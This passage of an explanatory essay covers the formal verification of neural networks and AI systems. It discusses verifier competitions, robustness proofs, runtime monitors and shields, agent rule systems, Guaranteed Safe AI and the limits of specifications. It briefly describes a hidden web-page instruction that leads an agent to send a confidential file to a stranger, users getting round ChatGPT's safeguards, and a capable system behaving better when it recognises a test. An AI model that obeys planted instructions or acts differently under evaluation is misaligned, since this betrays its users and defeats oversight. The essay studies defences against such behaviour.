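Three tools settled every ACAS Xu task within the limit of about two minutes per task. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign recognition networks, most of whose weights can only be 1 or −1. The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict difficulty, because much depends on how far the inputs may vary. Some of the VGG-16 properties, for example, allow only a single pixel to change.

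The 94% is the winner's share of tasks that participants voted into the main part of the competition, so it is not the chance of verifying an arbitrary network. Almost a third of those tasks concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the winner's share falls to 91%. The people who propose tasks also often simplify a network until verifiers can handle it. For one set of tasks, they replaced the main part of a well-known object detector with a much smaller network.

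The new format for properties may matter more in the long run than the scores. The old format could not describe a property that uses the same network twice, so hyperproperties required workarounds. The new format can, which is useful for fairness proofs that compare a network's outputs for two people. One of the first sets of properties to rely on it tested whether the ACAS Xu networks are *monotonic*, meaning roughly that moving an input in one direction never moves the output the wrong way. The winner found counterexamples to all 50 properties.

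Relying on a verification result means trusting the verifier, and the competition gives some idea of how far to trust it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim of proof is harder to check. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. A false claim would be hard to expose there because the people who made this set had removed most cases with counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets, though it may have a better method for vision transformers. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

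Many verifiers also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the chip that runs the network rounds its results. Two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get slightly different answers, so a network that barely satisfies a property on one machine can violate it on another.

### Why robustness is a weak stand-in for "recognises a pedestrian"

Many of the image tasks ask for *local robustness*. Let c be an image from a test set and ε a small number. The property is

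for every image x, if |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then class(x) = class(c)

where xᵢ and cᵢ are the brightness values of the two images. In words: if no value changes by more than ε, the network's answer stays the same. For the vision transformers, ε is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. Their images have 3,072 values, so even if we count only whole steps, one proof can cover more than 10^1,465 images. No amount of testing could do that.

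A proof of robustness does not show that a network can recognise pedestrians, since a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust. Each proof also covers only the neighbourhood of a single image, and the next picture from the car's camera will almost certainly lie outside all the neighbourhoods that anyone has checked. When a pedestrian takes one step, many pixel values change by far more than 1/255. Making ε large enough to allow for the step would not help, because the neighbourhood would then include pictures in which the pedestrian has faded into the road, and for those the answer *should* change.

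Researchers have tried to describe more natural changes to the input. In one set of competition tasks, the camera moves, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, a second network draws slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier checks that the classifier reads them all correctly. Slanted digits are closer to the changes people care about, but the proof covers only pictures that the second network can draw. If it draws slanted digits badly, the proof doesn't show that the classifier can read real ones.

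Making a network more robust can also make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results on a standard set of small photographs for networks trained to be easy to verify. With ε at 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and the winning verifier proved the answer both correct and robust for 66.0%. A network of the same design trained for 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. So a carmaker that wanted proofs for larger changes might have to accept a network that misses more pedestrians in ordinary pictures.

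### The challenges of "Verified AI"

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, ask what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects. Specification is one of five challenges they set out, three of which concern the environment E, the model M and the property P in E, M ⊨ P.

For the property to be verified, they suggest that "when the problem is too hard, perhaps we should change the problem". Engineers can specify the behaviour of the whole car instead of the network, for example by requiring the car to keep a minimum distance from any object while it moves. This requirement is much easier to write as a formula, and it doesn't refer to cameras or pedestrians.

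The environment is harder to model, because nobody can list everything in a city street that might matter. Verifiers often handle these unknowns by assuming that the environment can do anything. In traffic, every nearby driver may then swerve into the car at once, so the verifier reports crashes that would never happen. A model that restricts the environment too much would miss real crashes. Seshia and colleagues propose identifying the assumptions the car relies on, choosing ones it can monitor as it drives, and learning models of human drivers from data.

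The system is hard to model because the network is large and because some systems keep learning after their makers have verified them, so a proof may not hold once the weights change. The remaining two challenges concern tools and design. Verifiers would have to handle probabilities and quantities as well as yes-or-no properties, and generate realistic data for training and testing. Ideally, engineers would build the specification into training and design the rest of the car so that the network's mistakes do limited harm, partly through checks made while it drives.

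Specifying the behaviour of the whole car is good advice, but to prove that the car keeps its distance from pedestrians, a verifier still has to know what the camera will show when somebody steps off the kerb, in any coat and any weather. The property P no longer mentions pedestrians, but the environment model E now has to include something equally hard to define. ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its networks receive distances and angles, which the proofs assume are correct.

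### What has been proved about language models

A language model reads text and gives each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, a probability. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks in which the calculation for each token draws on other tokens. If the model always picks the most probable token, running it once on a prompt proves what it answers to that prompt on that machine. But 100,000 possible tokens allow 10^50 ten-token prompts, and real prompts are often much longer. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, as Dolcetti and colleagues point out, which is over a thousand times as many as VGG-16.

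The vision transformers in the table above classify images and have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) comes a little closer to language. The researchers trained one-layer transformers to name the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on how often the models answer correctly. "Largest" can be defined exactly, so the property covers the whole task and not just inputs near some examples.

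For such a small task, one can try every input, which means about 17 million lists if each has four numbers between 0 and 63. Gross and colleagues wanted shorter proofs because trying every input is hopeless for larger networks. They worked out how the transformers find the largest number and built 102 kinds of proof that relied on this explanation to different degrees. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network. A main difficulty was that small irregularities, which they had treated as noise in the explanation, added up and weakened the bounds.

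One of the sentence classifiers in the competition is meant to detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can meet its duty to answer honestly. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies the list. For each question in a data set, the designers collected misspelt and reworded versions and drew the smallest box, in 30 dimensions, that contained them all. The property to be verified is that the network classifies every point in the box as this kind of question.

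Together with a similar classifier for medical questions, this made 1,080 boxes. The winner proved the property for 418 and found counterexamples in the other 662, even though the designers had trained the networks to be robust in exactly these boxes. Some counterexamples may not matter in practice, since a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence. The proofs are limited too, because a user may phrase the question in a way that lands outside the box, and no proof covers the language model that turns sentences into numbers.

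For a model that writes text, it is often unclear what property to verify. Dolcetti and colleagues suggest that robustness could mean similar outputs for similar inputs, but inputs that differ by one word can require opposite answers, as with "you may take these tablets with alcohol" and "you may not take these tablets with alcohol".

### Value commitments in prose

Developers mostly state in prose how they want their language models to behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude. Both are long documents about honesty, helpfulness, avoiding harm and what to do when these aims conflict. The key words in the Model Spec have no exact meaning, so it is not a formal specification in the sense used here.

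Take the instruction not to help anyone cause serious harm. To prove that a model follows it, somebody would need a formula that separates harmful answers from harmless ones. A developer could train a second network J to grade answers and then write

for every prompt p, J(p, answer(p)) ≥ 0.9

This is a perfectly good formula, although it is far too large for present verifiers. But J is also a trained network and makes mistakes, so a proof that the model's answers satisfy J would not rule out harmful answers that J wrongly approves.

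A model's behaviour can be tested without a formal specification, because people or other language models can judge individual answers. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed and colleagues used language models to write test prompts and grade the replies. They tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own documents and reported compliance gaps of up to 20%. Such results depend on the prompts and the judges, so a high score shows only that the judges rated the model's answers to those prompts highly.

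Prose also makes contradictions harder to find. If the benefits office writes its rules as formulas, a tool can check whether a claimant's death leaves the program with no lawful next step. Two sentences in a behaviour document can both sound reasonable until a request brings them into conflict. For example, if a shopkeeper asks how to charge different prices in rich and poor districts, a model that is supposed to help businesses and care about fairness has to favour one aim over the other.

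Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts on a large scale. They generated requests that force a choice between two legitimate values and sent them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models differed significantly on more than 70,000 of these requests. Strong disagreement between models was a good sign of a problem in the documents. When the researchers read such cases, they found direct contradictions and passages open to several readings.

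Disagreement among the models suggests a conflict in the documents but doesn't prove one, since models can also differ because of how their developers trained them. Agreement doesn't show that the documents are consistent either, because all twelve models might resolve a contradiction in the same way. A developer who finds a real conflict can still rewrite the passage, much as an engineer repairs a program after seeing a counterexample. Unlike the engineer, though, the developer can't then rerun a proof and can only try more requests.

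## Can behaviour be kept within limits when the system itself cannot be verified?

Nobody can yet prove much about what a large language model will do, but a small program can check each of the model's actions before it takes effect. Suppose the benefits office lets a language model read each file and decide whether to suspend the payment. The model can't change the payment itself, so it sends a request to a *gate*, a few lines of code that carry out a suspension only if the office gave notice at least 14 days ago. Proving that the notice rule holds requires verifying the gate and showing that there is no other way to suspend a payment. The proof doesn't depend on how the language model behaves, so it still holds if the model is badly trained, if somebody tricks it, or if the office replaces it next year.

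The gate does not improve the model's decisions, so the model can still suspend the wrong people if they have had 14 days' notice.

A *monitor* is a component that follows a run and can intervene in it. A *shield* is a monitor that blocks or replaces actions that would break a specification. The Boeing 777 used a similar arrangement. According to Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), it flew with a sophisticated controller and kept in reserve a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747.

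### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out what the simplest kind of monitor can do. This monitor follows a program step by step and halts it just before a step that would break a rule. In one of his examples, the rule is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It switches to the second state when the program first reads a file, and halts the program if it then tries to send a message.

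Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor observes only one run, so each run must meet or fail the rule by itself. The monitor has no information about the future, so it cannot allow a violation that the program might make up for later. If it rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps. A rule that meets these three conditions is a safety property.

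The monitor can therefore enforce the office's notice rule, but not the equal-treatment rule, which compares two runs, or the liveness property that somebody eventually reads every reply.

A monitor can't enforce some safety properties either. The office's stricter rule requires a person to read each reply within 30 days. If a reply is still unread on day 30, the monitor can halt the program, but the deadline will still pass. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. A monitor could enforce this limit if it were measured in program steps instead of seconds, because a halted program takes no more steps. In general, a monitor has to be able to prevent the event that breaks the rule, and there are many events it can only observe.

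A monitor can sometimes enforce a stricter rule that implies the one people want. The office could forbid the program to read the nationality field. This rule is a safety property, and a program that obeys it can't treat two people differently because of what that field contains. Schneider says that monitors which purport to prevent leaks of information work this way. However, the stricter rule also forbids harmless behaviour, such as looking up a claimant's nationality to choose the language of a letter.

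The program must also be unable to alter the monitor, or it could reset the monitor's state to "no file read". The monitor must also cover every way of doing the forbidden thing. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels" of the program. If the office's nightly backup job can also write to the payments database, a proof about the gate doesn't show that the notice rule holds.

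### What a monitor can do by editing actions

Halting a program is a crude remedy. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that monitors can enforce some liveness properties if they can suppress a program's actions and insert their own, as well as halt it.

Suppose the office requires every suspension to be followed eventually by a letter explaining how to appeal. A halting monitor can't enforce this. If it lets the suspension through and the letter never comes, it is too late to stop the suspension. If it stops every suspension, it also stops programs that would have sent the letter. An editing monitor can hold the suspension back and let the program carry on as though the suspension had taken effect. If the program then produces the letter, the monitor releases both; otherwise the suspension never takes effect.

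The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings satisfy it. In a single case with one suspension at a time, the appeal-letter rule qualifies: if every suspension gets its letter, there is always a later moment at which no letter is outstanding, and the monitor can release what it has held. Renewal properties include all safety properties, some liveness properties and some that are neither. (The monitor must also be able to decide whether a finite run satisfies the property, and a run in which nothing happens must satisfy it.)

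The same rule may not qualify when applied to the whole office. The program suspends Anna's payment on Monday and Bilal's on Tuesday, writes to Anna on Wednesday, suspends Chloe's payment on Thursday, writes to Bilal on Friday, and so on. Everybody gets a letter, but at least one letter is always outstanding, so a monitor that waits until none is outstanding never releases anything. Ligatti and colleagues make this point about programs that open and close resources. The office can avoid the problem by using a separate monitor for each case.

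A monitor can't hold back some actions. If a program sends an email and needs the answer before it can continue, the monitor has to let the email go and can't recall it afterwards. Nor can it block a robot's arm movement and report to the robot's software that the arm has moved, because the robot's camera will show otherwise. A monitor also can't insert some actions, for instance because it lacks a secret key.

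Inserting actions is useful when the main system may fail or be compromised. *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* applies the idea to networks of industrial controllers that an attacker may have taken over. Its monitors suppress or correct wrong commands, and issue the right ones if the controller does not.

Halting monitors are easy to combine, because running several at once enforces all their rules, but editing monitors can conflict. For example, one might insert a letter giving notice while another suppresses all letters to a family that has just reported a death.

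A computer can sometimes construct the shield for robots and other machines that act in an environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues start from a temporal-logic formula and a rough model of the environment. Their method models the situation as a game between the system and its environment, and computes the states from which the system can avoid violating the formula forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then permits only actions that keep the system in these states. It has to look ahead because an action that is harmless in itself can still leave the system with no safe next action.

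### A robot that stops in time

A delivery robot shares a hospital corridor with people. An unverified network steers it, while a shield measures the distance to the nearest person and can apply the brakes. The specification requires the robot to be standing still before anyone can touch it.

The robot is moving at 1 m/s. Its brakes take hold 0.5 seconds after the gap becomes too small, and in that time the robot covers 0.5 m. It then slows by 0.5 m/s every second, so it needs 2 seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is 0.5 m/s, so it covers another metre. Altogether it needs 1.5 m and 2.5 seconds to stop.

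This is enough if everybody else stands still. If a person may walk towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, they can cover 3.75 m in those 2.5 seconds, so the robot has to start reacting when the gap is still 5.25 m. For a robot with speed v, reaction time T and braking rate b, and a person whose speed is at most h, the condition is

gap ≥ vT + v²/(2b) + h(T + v/b)

The first two terms are the distance the robot covers, and the last is the distance the person covers. Before the shield lets the network speed up, it applies the formula to the new speed:

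| Robot's speed | Robot covers | Time to stop | Person covers | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m | 1.5 s | 2.25 m | 2.75 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.5 m | 2.5 s | 3.75 m | 5.25 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 3 m | 3.5 s | 5.25 m | 8.25 m |

The proof that this works uses an invariant. While the robot brakes, the gap shrinks by at most v + h per second. The gap it still needs is v²/(2b) + hv/b, which shrinks by exactly v + h per second because v falls at the rate b. So if the gap is large enough when braking begins, it stays large enough until the robot has stopped. The proof involves only the gap, v, h and b, so it would be the same even if the network that steers the robot had 100 million parameters.

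With these brakes the robot won't be much use in a busy corridor, since it must move very slowly most of the time. Brakes four times as strong would reduce the gap at 1 m/s from 5.25 m to 2.25 m, a bigger improvement than any change to the network could bring.

The guarantee depends on the assumption about people. A nurse running to an emergency at 3 m/s from 5.25 m away meets the robot after about 1.4 seconds, when it is still moving at more than 0.5 m/s. To allow for somebody stepping out of a doorway 2 m ahead, the shield would have to treat every closed door as a person about to appear and limit the robot to about 0.33 m/s as it passes. The proof also assumes that the sensor detects everyone.

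Roboticists have tried monitors for this kind of rule. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated warehouse in which a monitor checked the distance between a robot on an overhead gantry and a human operator against limits derived from safety standards. Another team formalised 20 requirements for a robotic arm meant to catch space debris, and its monitors detected faults the researchers had deliberately introduced. Tests on a physical arm also showed that hardware limits could interfere with requirements that had seemed to hold in simulation.

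### Rules for software agents

Many language models now work as *agents*, carrying out tasks by running commands, changing files and sending messages. An agent that has read a confidential file may come across a web page with hidden instructions to send that file to a stranger. Schneider's two-state monitor would stop this without detecting the hidden instructions, but it would also stop the agent from sending any other message, including the one its user wanted.

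*AgentSpec* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, lets people write more selective rules. Each rule names an event (such as the agent being about to run a command), a condition to check, and a response if the condition holds, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. In the researchers' tests, the checks took milliseconds and prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by agents that write and execute code, and every hazardous action by simulated household robots. They also kept self-driving cars within the traffic laws in every scenario tested.

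The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For the household robots, about 96% of the actions its rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. The model's rules also identified 87% of the risky code and kept the cars from breaking the law in five of eight scenarios.

These test results are weaker evidence than the proof about the braking robot. A monitor can apply its rule every time and still miss an unsafe action because the rule's condition doesn't cover it. The rule "never transfer more than 1,000 euros" can be exact, since the monitor can read the amount. For "never run risky code", somebody has to list the signs of risk, and an agent may find a harmful command that shows none of them. Monitors meant to enforce ethical rules have the same problem.

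### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this approach to AI systems in general, including ones more capable than people. The paper has 17 authors, among them Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, as well as Seshia and Wing, whose earlier work on verification set out many of the difficulties. They propose that a system should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety, produced from three components:

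- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which says which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, in a form that others can check.

In the corridor, the world model consists of the formulas for braking and the limit on people's walking speed, and the specification requires the robot to stand still before anyone can touch it. Without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. One could verify, for instance, that the robot brakes whenever the measured gap is below 5.25 m, but not that it will stop before anyone can touch it.

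By "safety" Dalrymple and colleagues mean whatever matters most about a system's behaviour, so the specification need not be a safety property in the technical sense. For each component they consider a range of options, from weak to very ambitious:

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Most ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | a simulator learned from data, which nobody can inspect | causal models that human experts have audited | models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
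| Specification | people's ratings of the system's behaviour | exact rules for one setting | everything that people might want in every context |
| Verifier | tests | an estimated or proved upper bound on the probability of harm | a proof covering every input |

The guarantee can also account for uncertainty about the world model. Suppose there are two models of the corridor. In the first, nobody ever runs, and the probability that the moving robot touches someone in a given year is 0. In the second, people sometimes run, and the probability is 3 in 1,000. Developers who have no idea which model is right can require a bound that holds in both, which is 3 in 1,000. If they are 90% confident in the first model, they can use the weighted average, which is 0.3 in 1,000. These figures differ by a factor of ten for the same robot, so anyone reading the guarantee needs to know how the developers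 dealt with their uncertainty.

Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society decide through collective deliberation how much risk is acceptable, for example how many accidents of a given size per year. They argue that testing alone can't show that a system stays below such a limit. ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. A car that has driven a million miles without needing help probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only if driving conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave better during it.

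They compare their proposal with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging, but bridge engineers needed only a theory of steel, stone and wind, while a general AI system would need a world model that also covers the people it talks to.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

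Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple launched it in 2024. The plan was for an AI system, the "gatekeeper", to help build controllers with mathematical guarantees for uses such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. A convincing demonstration was supposed to help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

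In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have given £18 million to a single organisation for machine-learning research. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He had thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants.

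The money went into tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann gives a second reason for the change, which is that an international agreement to rely on gatekeepers had become less likely. She replaced Dalrymple as director, and he stayed on as an adviser. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

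According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks, but let projects from the first round finish. One of these teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA now funds eight cybersecurity projects with a total of £22 million, on targets ranging from code on millions of Android phones to ways of containing AI agents. ARIA has also opened a call for a small number of further projects, with a cut-off date of 31 October 2026.

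The change of plan isn't evidence that the original idea fails, since ARIA gave it up for other reasons. But the programme was the best-funded test of whether a gatekeeper could produce useful guarantees about physical systems, and ARIA has set most of that test aside. That question could remain open even if the cybersecurity projects succeed.

### The objection that nobody can model the world well enough

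In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that a strong guarantee about the real world requires a complete set of rules for how the world works and accurate data about its initial state, and that nobody has either. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to the complete rules that mathematics has. Even with perfect rules, poor measurements would yield only weak conclusions. Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verification have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have known about for decades.

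Some proposals would have a verifier prove that a molecule is harmless before a machine may produce it. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers still don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Society would be even harder to model, because people read about a system, form opinions of it and change their behaviour.

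Omohundro, one of the 17 authors, replied to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Responding partly to people who say that the halting problem makes general software impossible to verify, he argued that nobody needs to verify general software, because engineers can design systems so that proofs about them are possible. He also expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026 and thought much more verification would follow. Another commenter, who strongly favours software that comes with its own proof, still called the proposals "wildly unrealistic".

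Omohundro was largely right about theorem proving, as the recent proofs about Signal and other widely used software show. But his reply works better for software than for the world around it. Engineers can structure a program to make the proof easier, but bacteria and hospital visitors weren't designed to be verifiable, and better theorem provers don't reveal how bacteria or people behave.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue, more convincingly, that a world model can be useful without being accurate, as long as it is broad enough to include whatever happens. The shield in the corridor doesn't need a model of human psychology because it allows for every possible path at up to 1.5 m/s, including many that people would be very unlikely to take. Ammann's plan also includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the model and raise an alarm when they don't fit. If the sensor detects someone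 moving at 3 m/s, the robot can start braking early, though sometimes not early enough.

A broad model, however, restricts what the system can do. Even the robot has to slow down at every door. For a language model that gives advice to millions of people, a model of its readers that is broad enough to be safe has to include somebody who will misuse almost any sentence, so the only system that passes is one that never answers. Proponents therefore mostly look for applications in narrow domains. An electricity grid, for example, has to keep its frequency within set limits, its controller has a limited number of actions, and engineers have long experience of how fast demand can change. A model of the grid can be broad enough to be safe and still allow the controller to act.

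### The objection that there is no formula for harm

Even a perfect model of the world would only predict what happens. The specification has to define which of these outcomes are harmful and which the system caused, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither "harmful" nor "caused" is easy to formalise.

Suppose the robot stands still in the corridor, as its specification requires, and blocks a nurse, who reaches a patient a minute too late. This does not break the rule about distance. A more general rule might compare what happened with what would have happened if the robot had stayed in its dock. Under that rule the robot caused harm, because the nurse would have arrived in time without it. But if a porter's trolley would otherwise have blocked the corridor, the patient would have fared no better without the robot, so the robot would be blameless under the rule, though many people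 would disagree.

Ammann's example of a specification uses a similar comparison. It sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to the system doing nothing. This suits a robot whose absence would hurt nobody, but it is less suitable for software that helps decide which patients in an emergency department need urgent care. If the software overlooks a heart attack, the patient may be no worse off than if it had done nothing, but this would still be a serious failure. The comparison should probably be with a competent nurse, which would require defining what a competent nurse would have done.

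Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the obstacles to specifying correct behaviour are theoretical as well as practical, partly because the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own outputs is NP-complete even in simplified versions. This result proves less than it may seem to, because checking simple properties of ReLU networks is also NP-complete, and verifiers still settle many useful cases. The nurse and trolley examples are a more serious problem, because a faster computer would not help with them.

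Proponents reply that work can start without a general definition of harm. Researchers, including Halpern, another of the 17 authors, have proposed formal definitions of causation and harm, and in a particular setting developers can often replace "harm" with something measurable. They can also require a system to satisfy several specifications at once, so that a gap in one matters less. For the corridor, they could add a rule that the robot must never block a doorway for more than ten seconds. Each such rule covers a harm that somebody has thought of. In a hospital corridor, people may have thought of most harms, but that is much less likely for a system that can write any text or run any program.

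### The objection that narrow guarantees leave the main danger untouched

Both replies depend on keeping the system to a narrow task, but the arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic are mostly about general systems. Hatfield-Dodds likes using AI to write verified software, but says it can't replace work on the safety of AI itself. If the plan is to build such tools instead of generally capable AI, he thinks general systems will outcompete them. Shielding one company's grid controller also doesn't stop a competitor from releasing an unrestricted agent.

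Dalrymple and colleagues maintain that systems with guarantees could remain competitive with those without. ARIA has since given up part of that hope. It originally assumed that dangerous general-purpose AI might not become openly available, and now says that this assumption has proved false. The programme therefore tries to protect what such AI might attack. Dalrymple's leading example in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose equipment once communicated over dedicated wires and now often uses the internet.

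A firewall of this kind limits what an attacker's AI can do without anyone having to verify, or even identify, that AI. It also does not require a formal definition of harm, because the specification can define which messages may pass. It does not protect against an AI that persuades an employee to open the connection from inside.

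## How can anyone tell whether the specification says what was meant?

The benefits office may suspend a payment only if it gave notice at least 14 days earlier:

G (suspended → n + 14 ≤ t)

Here t is today's date and n is the day on which the office gave notice of the present suspension. The rule is meant to give everyone a chance to object, pay or make other plans before they lose the money. A program can satisfy the formula on every run and still defeat that purpose.

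### Two suspensions that the rule allows

On day 100 the office writes to Maria that it will suspend her payment on day 114 because she owes 300 euros from 2024. She pays the debt on day 105. On day 110 the office discovers a second debt, and on day 114 the program suspends her payment because of it. She had 14 days' notice of a suspension on that date, so n is 100 and the formula is true, even though she had no chance to respond to the second debt.

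Omar has moved house, and the office's last two letters to his old address came back. The program still sends his notice there on day 100 and suspends his payment on day 114.

Both runs exploit a loose definition of n, so the office can tighten it. For each debt k, let n(k) be the day on which the office first posted a warning about debt k to an address that it had no record of being wrong. If it never posted one, n(k) is infinite. The repaired rule, for each debt k, is

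G (suspended(k) → n(k) + 14 ≤ t)

The formula means that whenever the office withholds a payment because of a debt, it posted a warning about that debt at least 14 days earlier, to an address it had no reason to doubt.

This blocks both suspensions but still allows others. Omar's letter may be returned undelivered on day 107. The office had no record of a problem when it posted the letter, so n(k) stays at 100 and the program suspends his payment a week later. Another claimant may be in hospital for those weeks, or unable to read the language of the letter. The office could also post a warning about every debt on the day it records the debt, including debts it has no plans to collect, and suspend the payment two years later without warning the claimant again.

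The office could easily add a condition for returned letters, but it would struggle to add one for hospital stays because it usually doesn't know about them. A rule that gave every claimant "a fair chance to respond" would cover all these cases, but somebody would then have to define a fair chance.

### What the available checks can find

No tool can compare a formula with a purpose directly. The available checks compare the formula with something that people can judge more easily.

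In a *consistency* check, a solver searches for a run that satisfies every rule. If there is none, the rules contradict each other. The same check works for formalised ethical rules. The office's rules pass because the solver finds a run in which nobody dies, even though a reported death can make the rules impossible to satisfy. To expose the conflict, somebody has to ask for a run in which a relative reports a death before the office has given notice.

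A *vacuity* check looks for formulas that are true only because their condition never arises. Suppose the program marks a suspended payment as "on hold", while the formula tests for the word "suspended". The condition is then never true, so the notice rule holds whatever the program does. An engineer can detect this by having the verifier try to prove G (suspended → false). If the proof succeeds, no run contains a suspension as the formula defines it. The check takes little effort but often finds few problems. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 specifications that language models had written for small programs and that a verifier had accepted along with the code. Only 104 were trivial, either because their condition never arose or because they allowed every output.

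The office can also collect *example runs*, some that it knows should pass and some that it knows should fail, and check whether the formula classifies them correctly. Maria's and Omar's runs should fail, but the original formula accepts both. Such cases are hard to think of. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) took its examples from a programming-contest site where competitors try to break each other's solutions. These examples exposed faulty specifications that the site's official tests had missed. A benefits office could use cases that claimants won on appeal.

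Examples expose some mistakes in a specification more reliably than others. The VerusEval researchers took specifications that matched a trusted reference and altered them in 943 ways. Their examples exposed 82% of the alterations, but none of the 72 that made the requirements on the output stricter than the reference's. The examples missed these because their correct outputs all came from a working program that happened to meet the stricter requirements. The office would have the same problem if its specification wrongly required the *largest* permitted deduction and all its examples came from a program that always takes the largest.

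*Mutation* means breaking the program on purpose and running the proof again. Suppose an engineer changes the program so that it posts every letter without an address. The proof of the original notice rule still succeeds, which shows that the rule ignores addresses, even if nobody has thought of a case like Omar's. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 3,910 short verified programs. One of them works out how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that always answers 0 therefore passes too, even though the right answer for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1 is 462.

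Silva and colleagues showed that 3,323 of the specifications, or 85%, were *weak*, meaning that they allow more than one output for at least one input. That isn't always a mistake. The office's deduction rule is weak because it deliberately allows any deduction up to a limit. Mutation can show people what a specification leaves open, but they have to decide whether they wanted it open.

Mutation can't reveal the problem with hospital stays, because the program has no line about hospitals to break. Somebody has to read the formula and notice what is missing, which is harder for a reader who already knows what it is supposed to mean. For example, a specification for a program that sorts a list might require only that the output be in increasing order. Many readers would approve it, although a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

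*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the reading between two language models. The first translates the formula into plain English without access to the requirement, and the second compares the translation with the requirement. On a set of 3,234 pairs of requirements and formulas, this method was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than giving both texts to a single model. It still missed about 5% of the faulty specifications in one formal language and 12% in another, and across four languages it wrongly rejected between 8% and 22% of the faithful ones.

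The second model can compare the translation only with the written requirement, which may not mention hospitals either. The office should read the formula back to claimants too: "We can stop your money if we posted a letter about that debt at least 14 days ago, to an address we had no reason to doubt. It doesn't matter whether you got it." Anyone who has come home from hospital to a pile of post will see immediately that the office could stop their money before they had read the letter. This is probably the most useful check for rules like this one, provided the office asks more than a handful of people.

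### Smith's argument about models and the world

In *The limits of correctness*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that there is a gap that no proof can close. He began with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The people who assessed the report doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had detected the rising moon, which its designers had not allowed for.

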